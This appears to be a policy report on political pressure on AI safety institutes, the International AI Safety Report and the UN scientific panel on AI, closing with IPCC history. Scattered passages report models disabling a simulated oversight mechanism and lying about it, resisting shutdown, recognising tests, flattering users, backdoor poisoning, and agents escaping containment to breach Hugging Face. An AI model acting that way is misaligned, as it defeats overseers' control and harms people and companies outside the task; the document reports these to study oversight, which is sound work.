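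In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, following the president's order on terminology. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

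### How much the names explain

| | UK, before | UK, after | US, before | US, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, then CAISSI |
| Stated remit | All risks, from bias to the most extreme | Serious risks with security implications | Voluntary testing and guidelines | "Demonstrable" security risks, foreign models, US interests abroad |
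| Budget | £100 million in start-up money | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Director | Oliver Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Elizabeth Kelly | Two departures in 2026, then an acting head |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary, before release | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Publications | Included joint tests of US models with the American institute | About 70 posts by October 2026, then the Zero Energy results | Included joint tests of US models with the British institute | Mainly Chinese models; halt on most reviews since June 2026 |

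The institutes' priorities changed along with their names in 2025. Kyle dropped bias from the British institute's focus when he announced its new name. Lutnick's announcement of the American institute's new name used the phrase "demonstrable risks" and put new emphasis on foreign systems. These changes were a real loss for researchers who wanted either government to test models for discrimination.

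But the new name is a poor explanation for most of what happened afterwards. The American institute was already short of money when it still had "safety" in its title, with no more than $10 million from Congress for the 2024 fiscal year. Its current allocation is $10 million, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counts this year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the British budget at nearly six times the American one. The halt in publication came a full year after Lutnick's announcement, and CAISI gained access to more companies' models in the meantime.

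The switch to CAISSI is a useful check because the administration changed the name but almost nothing in the remit. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center had lost its directors and stopped publishing before it was renamed.

A single cause may still explain all of these changes. An administration that dislikes the word "safety" may also be more willing to dismiss a former Anthropic researcher and classify test results, so the new name could have been an early sign of both. That seems plausible for the United States, but a name change is an unreliable sign, because the British government dropped the same word and then gave its institute £240 million. Two institutes are too few to settle the matter, but knowing who controlled each institute's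 money, director and publications would have helped predict more than knowing its name.

Of those three, control over publication did the most direct damage. The instruction of June 2026 stopped outsiders from reading finished reports, even though the testing went on. A small budget limits how many models CAISI can test, and the turnover of directors weakens it in arguments within government, but neither blocks access to finished reports.

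Some people told the Associated Press that CAISI's new closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There is some evidence for the claim about prominence. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a decision that came out of a contest among people with influence over the president. In Britain, by contrast, Leung advises the prime minister on AI as well as working at AISI, and the institute's findings reach other agencies. There is less evidence that closeness brings money. AISI got its £240 million while it still belonged to an ordinary department, and the most concrete plan for raising CAISI's budget was a bill in Congress that would double it to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law.

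AISI has since also moved closer to the head of government. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. It now sits in the prime minister's own office, beside a taskforce that promotes economic growth and the use of AI across the public sector, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

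Yet AISI published its incident analysis and the Zero Energy results after the move was announced, so being closer to power has not stopped it from publishing so far. Burnham's government also announced the arrangement, and Parliament questioned it within days. The American arrangement is informal and known only from anonymous former officials, so outsiders can't easily find out who is allowed to change a report. Still, AISI now shares an office with people whose job is to promote AI, and a few months is too short to tell how that will affect its work.

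### What international assessors can still use

The International AI Safety Report loses little from the British cut because it dropped bias from its 2026 edition anyway. The UN panel covers a wider subject, including human rights and democracy, so it will have to look elsewhere for government tests of how models treat different groups of people.

The American halt is more serious for both. Assessors can cite a published evaluation, examine its method and check it against other results. They cannot do any of this with CAISI's unpublished evaluations of unreleased models or the NSA's classified scores. CAISI's recent published reports could also mislead them, because those reports cover the weaknesses of Chinese models much more fully than those of the American models that outperform them. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared four months before the halt, so the next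 edition will be the first to show the effect.

Cooperation between the institutes has survived in a weaker form. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results, giving readers two governments' judgement of American models. The Kimi K3 report shows that the institutes can still do this for a Chinese model. By February 2026, the wider International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that suits members that no longer call themselves safety institutes. The network met in Seoul in July to work on common methods for evaluating models. Shared methods make results from different countries easier to compare, but only if each government lets its institute publish those results.

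International assessors therefore depend heavily on AISI for government test results on the leading American models. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, in which developers describe the models' risks, credit several vulnerability discoveries to AISI and none to CAISI. But the companies give AISI access voluntarily, and they are subject to American law. The US government has already imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and a similar order could keep a future model from British testers.

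## What did the International AI Safety Report lose when the United States stopped backing it?

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, lists Saif M. Khan of the US Commerce Department among its government-nominated advisers. The second edition, published in February 2026, lists no American adviser. The other 29 countries that nominated someone for the first edition all appear again, as do the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

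### What Washington withdrew

When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not answer press questions about the decision.

Staying would have committed the administration to very little. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, describes the report as "backed by" its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues explain in the report that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. A government can therefore nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings, which makes it less likely that one passage prompted the United States to leave. The decision also fits a wider withdrawal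 from international commitments, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But the administration signed the Delhi summit's declaration later in February, so it was not refusing every international text on AI and may have objected to the report's content.

The US backing for the first edition came from the Biden administration. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and the report came out nine days after Trump took office. It is harder to say when his administration withdrew. Two shorter reports from October and November 2025 still describe the panel as representing 30 countries, which suggests a break in the last weeks before the second edition was published. But that count is weak evidence, because the UK government also counted 30 nations in July 2025, when Australia's place was vacant. The American place could have been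 vacant too.

The administration could withdraw only its own support. American scientists take part as individuals, and nine of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition worked at US universities. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts again, and OpenAI did so for the first time. The new edition still drew on US government research, including NIST's tests of how attackers can hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. Work on the report continued because its secretariat was in Britain and Canada.

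The report therefore mainly lost a way to reach readers in Washington. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and no American official now has that job. Some officials read drafts of the 2026 edition, so the government knew roughly what was in it. But the Commerce Department also runs the American testing centre, whose staff are among those in government best placed to use the report.

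### The editions side by side

Bengio's team published the two shorter reports, called Key Updates, because he thought AI was changing too fast for "a single yearly publication to keep pace". The UK government issued both. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for several risks, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. The table compares the UK government's 2025 full edition with Bengio and colleagues' 2026 full edition, using their contributor lists, contents pages and references. For 2025, "social harms" includes bias, effects on jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026, it includes effects on jobs and human autonomy.

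| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries nominating advisers | 30 | 29 |
| International bodies nominating advisers | 3 | 3 |
| Writers, not counting the Chair | 30 | 33 |
| Writers at US universities | 12 | 9 |
| Senior advisers at US universities | 9 of 32 | 7 of 24 |
| Companies reviewing drafts | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society groups reviewing drafts | 19 | 30 |
| References | 1,366 | 1,451 |
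| Main chapters | 3 | 3 |
| Risks with their own section | 13 | 8 |
| Pages on malicious use | 26 | 26 |
| Pages on loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Pages on unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Pages on social harms | 47 | 12 |

The report's narrower subject, rather than American hostility, explains at least part of the fall in writers at US universities. Those who left included Emma Strubell, who has studied the energy that language models use; Deborah Raji, who has studied bias in facial recognition; and Shayne Longpre, who works on consent and copyright in training data. The 2026 edition has no section on any of those subjects. The American share of the senior advisers, who review the text, also barely changed.

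China's involvement also changed slightly. Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 edition, is not on the 2026 list of reviewers. The Chinese government still nominated an adviser, and two senior advisers still came from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The largest change is in what the report covers. Social harms fell from 54% of the pages on specific risks in 2025 to 24% in 2026. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, rose from 30% to 51%, and loss of control rose from 11% to 16% even though that section became shorter. The administration disliked talk of catastrophe, but the edition it declined to back gave catastrophe a larger share of these pages.

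### Did the findings soften?

Comparing changes in the report's wording with changes in the evidence is useful because a milder sentence is not evidence of political pressure if the research behind it also became more reassuring.

| Finding | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons: what AI can do | Systems have "displayed some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" | Systems can provide "details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions" |
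| Biological and chemical weapons: remaining barriers | Real attempts "still require substantial additional resources and expertise" | "It remains difficult to assess" how far material barriers still hold people back |
| Loss of control: current systems | "Broad consensus" that current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks, but they are improving" |
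| Loss of control: likelihood | "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and some give it a modest likelihood | Some consider it implausible, others "sufficiently likely" to "merit attention" |
| Jobs | "Many people could lose their current jobs", though new work may offset this | "Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment", but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers |

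The finding on weapons became stronger because of new test results. The most striking evidence in the 2025 report was that evaluators preferred OpenAI's o1 model's plans for producing biological weapons to those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices. The 2026 report cited a study in which a newer model, o3, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. It also cited a trial, using harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon, in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. The report kept the opposing evidence, including earlier trials that had found little or no effect and the view of some experts that equipment, materials and laboratory skill still stop novices.

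The report also became milder on jobs, and again evidence supported the change. Studies from the United States and Denmark had found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. The report also included several other studies that had found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The first Key Update had already described the overall effect on jobs and wages as limited.

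The section on loss of control is harder to judge. The sentence most open to political attack survived almost word for word. Both editions report that some experts think losing control could plausibly lead to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The evidence became more worrying. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested.

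The 2026 edition's summary of expert opinion left out those who think loss of control is likely, one of three groups in the 2025 edition. It cited no survey showing that those experts had changed their minds. It also cut a quotation from a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The report softened on these two points even though the evidence had become more alarming.

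That could be a response to pressure, but ordinary editing would produce the same result. The section lost two pages, and merging three groups into two saves space. Twenty of the 33 writers were new, as were both lead writers, and new writers tend to phrase things differently. Only the drafts and the reviewers' comments could show who asked for the change and why.

The second edition removed the finding on bias altogether. The first edition, published in 2025, had an eight-page section warning that AI systems can "amplify social and political biases, causing concrete harm". It reported that the evidence had grown over the previous year, with studies showing, for example, that language models respond differently to African American English, so weaker evidence cannot explain the removal. The UK government had also announced that the second edition would "build on the content of the first".

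Bengio gave another explanation in his foreword, writing that after "extensive consultation" the team had narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is most useful. The narrower focus would also help the report complement the UN panel, which has a wider subject. This division of labour is sensible, but the UN panel had published nothing by February 2026, and its preliminary report did not appear until July.

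The timing leaves room for suspicion. Planning for the second edition ran from February to July 2025, starting in the month when Vance dismissed "AI safety" in Paris and the British institute dropped bias from its own work. But the second edition also dropped the sections on privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, few of which had much to do with the American complaints about censorship. Either a decision to specialise or a wish to avoid arguments with governments and companies would explain all the cuts, though if the writers hoped to keep Washington's support this way, they failed.

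The second Key Update is better evidence of candour, because it included results unwelcome to American companies when the administration was already hostile. It reported that attackers given ten tries could still trick models into bypassing their safeguards about half the time. It also cited research showing that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

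### Dependence on Britain

Losing British support would do far more damage than losing American support has done. Britain commissioned the report, owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. The copyright matters least, because an open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text with acknowledgement, so another host could build on earlier editions.

The staff would be harder to replace. Eight of the ten people in the secretariat for the 2025 edition worked for the British institute, and the other two worked for Mila in Quebec. For the 2026 edition, nine worked for the institute and five for Mila. With Mila's larger share, more experienced staff would remain if Britain withdrew, but five people could not easily do the work of 14.

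The writers' independence also depends on British goodwill. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the government agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". There is no sign that Britain has broken that agreement, but it is a promise rather than a law, and a later government could offer less. Ministers have already changed how they present the report. Peter Kyle and his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, wrote in their joint foreword to the first edition that "safety brings trust!" A year later, the British foreword, by the AI minister Kanishka Narayan, was headed "Building a secure future for AI". It used the word "safety" only in the names of the report and of Narayan's post.

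Since then, Britain has abolished the department that published both editions. The British government would also have a reason to want a quieter report if it were worried about losing its institute's early access to American models, although there is no public evidence that ministers have asked for one.

Little is known about the next edition. The UK government (2025) promised to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term home, but it confirmed Bengio as Chair only "for 2025". He stayed on for the 2026 edition and now also co-chairs the UN panel. The first two editions each came out within weeks of an international summit, so a third on the same schedule would appear in early 2027. By early December 2026, there had been no prominent announcement of its date, budget or the summit at which governments would receive it.

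If a third edition appears, its section on loss of control will be a good test of candour. The 2026 edition described three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system must be capable enough, it must tend to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that "all three" factors (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it) had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

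People stopped the incident, so it was not a loss of control under the 2026 edition's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel's broader definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A third edition will have to keep or change the statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. OpenAI and Hugging Face reviewed the last edition and may well be asked to comment on that statement.

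## Does a United Nations mandate protect an AI assessment better?

The General Assembly gave the UN's scientific panel on AI a mandate that the United States could not block. When the United States opposed appointing the panel's members in February 2026, it lost by 117 votes to 2. But the Assembly gave the panel no new money, and a majority of governments can change the panel's instructions. By November, the governments that pay for the panel were objecting to a resolution that supported it.

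### A vote the United States lost

The Assembly created the panel in resolution 79/325 in August 2025, and the United States did not force a vote on it, although it forced one on another text at the same meeting. That text was about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and the United States cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

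The negotiators had argued over how much control governments should have over the panel. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the final terms, governments vote on the panel's members but not on what they write. Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote* reported that staff from two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications.

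The United States asked for a recorded vote when the list of 40 names reached the Assembly. Its delegate said that the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum where governments discuss AI policy, were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "attempt to regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described him as an expert in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine's delegate said that he had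 close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank.

The American objection is weak against the panel alone, because the panel cannot regulate anything, but it makes more sense against the whole arrangement. The panel must present its annual report to the Global Dialogue, which exists partly to build agreement on how to govern AI. A government that rejects global governance therefore has a reason to oppose the research that informs it.

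No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the American objection had no effect. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel despite it. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, about three weeks after the current US presidential term ends. They could therefore outlast the administration that opposed them if the Assembly keeps the panel going after its 2027 review. The wide voting margin overstates the panel's support, though, because 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

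Washington does have some indirect influence over the panel. The Secretary-General draws up the list of members, and the United States can veto any candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council. It also controls who enters the country, and the Global Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that American visa restrictions kept the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, from attending the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in September for a second year. There is no sign that Washington plans to treat the panel this way. The co-chairs launched their preliminary report by video link, so refusing them visas would not stop them from presenting the next one.

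### The preliminary report and its reception

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Despite American opposition, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It added that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

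The panel also covered several subjects that the International AI Safety Report had dropped five months earlier, including environmental effects and the concentration of AI development. It estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It linked chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. This range suggests that an assessment with a UN mandate can cover both catastrophic risks and everyday harms, though not necessarily in equal depth.

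The co-chairs had deliberately made no policy recommendations, but Secretary-General António Guterres added a political message at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A government that already suspects the panel of preparing the way for regulation may not distinguish between the scientists and the head of the organisation that appointed them.

Five days later, the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The United States had called the forum an overreach but still attended, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, growing the economy and protecting liberty. The European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion held later that month, in which participants gave the Geneva meeting a mixed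 but broadly constructive review. Some credited the panel with extending the UN's discussion beyond "capacity-building" (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) to safety and security. Others found the talks abstract.

Before the meeting, organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In February, China's delegate had urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The panel needs these governments' votes to survive, which gives its members a reason to shift space in a short annual report from dangers to development. This pressure would be harder to notice than an American attack, because the governments are not hostile to the panel and their request fits its mandate to study opportunities as well as risks.

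The panel could also lose the forum that receives its work, because the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

### A brief on a real incident

The Assembly also allowed the panel to publish shorter "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. The first, released on 21 September 2026, covered the breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The agents escaped their test environment and carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not detect the breach for days and that the FBI became involved. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said publicly that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. The company was then still checking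 whether the breach had affected its customers' data.

In its announcement, the UN Scientific Panel on AI offered two explanations. The "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were improving more slowly than AI's capabilities. The more serious possibility was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide their actions.

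The remedy depends on the cause. Better-run tests would prevent most repeats if carelessness was the main cause. But if the training methods are at fault, a more secure test environment would help only until an agent could understand it and plan around it. The panel did not settle whether safeguards designed today would still work at that point.

The panel did conclude that stopping this incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents today, especially as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor. It also found that the problem for governments was shifting from AI models to the agents built on them, because a failure in one organisation could spread to others and across borders. It therefore suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves.

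The panel looked to other dangerous industries for practical measures. Qinghua Lu, a member who specialises in AI engineering, pointed to the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. Lu thought these would need adapting and might not be enough for more autonomous agents.

The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat its own uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It kept its findings about the incident separate from its discussion of where more capable agents might lead. This candour lets readers tell which claims rest on the incident and which are about the future. The announcement's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" was less careful. Although other companies have reported similar behaviour by their models, that is a lot to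 infer from an incident that the panel attributed, by default, to neglected precautions.

The brief came out ten weeks after the attack, one week after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and as world leaders were arriving in New York. The panel released an unedited advance version to meet that date. In the debate that followed, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier and more than mentioned climate change or human rights. Many treated AI as a question of governance.

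The brief deserves little credit for this. OpenAI's disclosures and the American argument over a slowdown were already in the news, and no government appears to have announced a policy in response to the brief. The panel showed that it could publish an unwelcome assessment quickly, but there is much less evidence that governments acted on it.

### Has the panel shown that it is independent?

In July, a week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker and colleagues, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not yet established its independence. They had no obvious wish to see it fail, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

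Their most convincing criticism is about money. The panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not say how much each had given, whether the help came as cash or in kind, or what conditions applied. It also did not publish declarations of its members' financial interests. Tucker and colleagues said readers therefore could not check whether anyone had captured the panel, though the missing information was not evidence that anyone had. They noted that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence.

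They also argued that the report gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk while treating the harms and inequalities caused by existing systems more thinly, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Catastrophic risk may well deserve the prominence, but the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its subjects, so a sceptical reader cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

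The critics had a weaker case when they said it was unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The preliminary report states that the panel had "full discretion" over the content. Its members had promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source, and the three people who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on substance. The UN also says that the findings do not need its approval. These statements address the critics' question, though they are only assurances, and the panel described no similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs who came from UN bodies.

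The panel does not appear to have replied to the critics directly. They had proposed five remedies:

- a published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements
- records of the panel's deliberations and its responses to outside experts
- an open account of competing views, with a standard vocabulary for uncertainty
- full declarations of interests and funding, and a committee that can make members with a conflict stand aside
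- pooled funding, and a clear separation between the scientists and their secretariat

The request for a published method should be easy to accept, because a friendly government had already made it. When the Assembly appointed the members in February, Britain's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

Separating the panel from its secretariat would be harder. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat and has its own policy aims. The panel cannot move its secretariat elsewhere without help from the UN or its member states.

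Others criticized the report on different grounds. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that its language obscured who was responsible for AI's effects, though he praised a passage in which the panel blamed design and deployment decisions. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argued that the UN's plans would strengthen the concentration of power that the panel had warned about. Neither shared Washington's complaint that the UN should stay out of the subject.

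### Support from Russia

In November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which discusses economic matters. The draft backed the panel and the Global Dialogue and affirmed the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant).

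The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release of 25 November cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant reported 42 abstentions.

The objectors had different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union, represented by Ireland, complained that the text broke with a previous commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia replied that the text did not duplicate anything. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions.

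None of these objections was to the panel's science, and the European Union had welcomed the panel in February. The vote therefore shows that a group of governments can make the panel part of their own dispute without its consent, not that the panel has lost 57 supporters. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue, which suggests it saw some risk that others might stretch them.

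Russia's sponsorship could also harm the panel's reputation in Washington, where officials can now describe it as a project backed by Russia and North Korea. That would be unfair to the 40 scientists, who did not write the resolution. The International AI Safety Report is less exposed to this problem because no assembly votes on it, although it depends far more on the goodwill of one government.

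Funding is a further complication. The panel's three government donors are Japan, Germany and Spain. Japan voted against the Russian draft, and Germany and Spain belong to the European Union, which objected to it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funds for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue, and passing the text did not solve that problem.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, Kommersant reported. Every UN member has a seat on the Second Committee, so the Assembly's vote will probably be similar to the Committee's. The Assembly's 2027 review matters more. A majority could again outvote the United States and renew the mandate, but it could not make Germany, Japan and Spain keep funding the work.

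## How did the IPCC survive thirty years of political attack?

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has completed six full assessments since 1988. In that time its opponents have targeted one of its authors, one of its chairs, its budget and, since 2025, all official American participation. Hundreds of scientists were still drafting the seventh assessment in December 2026. By then the most urgent threat to their work came from governments that had stayed in the panel.

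### An author and a chair

The first big fight was over one sentence in the IPCC's second assessment. In November 1995, delegates from nearly 100 countries met in Madrid to approve the summary of the assessment's volume on climate science. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any statement that people were already changing the climate, and the meeting argued at length over which adjective to use before settling on "a discernible human influence on global climate". The evidence was in chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

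After Madrid, Santer revised the chapter in response to comments from reviewers and governments. He also cut a closing summary that the other chapters did not have. The Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied for oil, coal and car companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never witnessed "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process".

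Seitz was right that the text had changed, and some of the deleted sentences had expressed doubt that anyone had yet traced the warming to greenhouse gases specifically. But the historian Paul Edwards and the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who examined the episode in 2001, found that Santer had broken no rule. Under IPCC procedure, authors were expected to respond to comments. The procedure was vague about changes made so late, though, which made the accusation somewhat plausible.

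Santer spent much of the following year defending himself, and some critics called for his dismissal. The IPCC did not withdraw or weaken the finding. About 40 scientists signed Santer's published reply, and a month after Seitz's article most ministers at UN climate talks in Geneva, including the American delegation, endorsed the assessment. In 1999 the panel closed the gap in its rules by appointing review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with review comments.

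The next campaign succeeded in removing its target, Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank who chaired the IPCC while it produced its third assessment. In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, obtained the memo and published it in April 2002. By then the State Department had backed another candidate, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri, and that month governments elected him by 76 votes to Watson's 49.

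The memo proves what ExxonMobil wanted, but it is weaker evidence of why Watson lost. The United States had one vote, and developing countries had their own good reason to support Pachauri, because none of them had yet provided a chair. The findings did not become milder under Pachauri. In the third assessment, the IPCC had called it "likely" that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming, and in the fourth, published in 2007, it called this "very likely".

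Removing Watson as IPCC chair did not give anyone control of the text, because the chair runs meetings and speaks for the panel while separate teams write the chapters. Replacing Bengio would matter more, because he has the final say over the International AI Safety Report. After later attacks on its reputation, including those in 2009 and 2010 over hacked emails and a false claim about Himalayan glaciers, the panel tightened its procedures but did not abandon its conclusions.

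### Who replaced the American money

In 2017, Donald Trump's first administration stopped the United States' payments of about $2 million a year to the IPCC. The IPCC (2018) lists no American payment for that year. The panel ran a deficit of 1.15 million Swiss francs (roughly the same in dollars) and had to draw on its reserves.

Other governments quickly promised to help. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2017) reported that the Netherlands would double its contribution. In November, French president Emmanuel Macron told UN climate talks that the panel would "not miss a single euro", and Germany and Britain also promised more money, according to Science|Business' *Macron makes pledge Europe will cover shortfall in funding for climate science* (2017). The table compares the payments the IPCC listed for that year with those in its next accounts (IPCC, 2019).

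| Payments in Swiss francs | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 687,490 | 1,360,043 |
| European Union | 753,807 | 1,164,258 |
| France | 87,281 | 935,415 |
| Mexico | 0 | 476,711 |
| United States | 0 | 388,183 |
| Germany | 350,215 | 383,804 |
| United Kingdom | 293,636 | 151,893 |
| Netherlands | 163,034 | 113,311 |
| All contributors | 5,144,444 | 8,123,056 |

Macron kept his promise. The extra money from France, Norway, Mexico and the European Union equalled about four-fifths of the total rise. Mexico's payment was the most surprising, because the country had given only 44,224 francs in the panel's first three decades. Germany added little. The British total fell, but the 2017 figure had included two British payments. The United States paid again in October 2018, while Trump was still in office. Income stayed high the following year, at 7.7 million francs, according to the IPCC (2020).

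The IPCC's survival is hard to credit to a large number of small funders, because Norway, the European Union and France supplied 43% of its money in 2018, even though the number of contributors had risen from 23 in 2013 to 39 that year. At least 45 countries had paid something by 2017, according to the panel's own records, but many of them gave very little. Saudi Arabia had contributed 16,500 francs in total, all of it before 2005. Climate Action's *Countries to increase financial contributions to the IPCC* named 20 regular national contributors, but its conclusion that more than 80% of members had never paid anything is an exaggeration.

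The panel also had income that did not depend on voluntary contributions, because members of the UN climate convention must pay into its core budget, which supports the IPCC. *Climate negotiators rally to protect IPCC science funding*, from climatechange.ie, reports that when the convention's staff proposed ending that support for 2018 and 2019, most countries at talks in Bonn rejected the idea. One objection was that purely voluntary payments would let some countries benefit without contributing.

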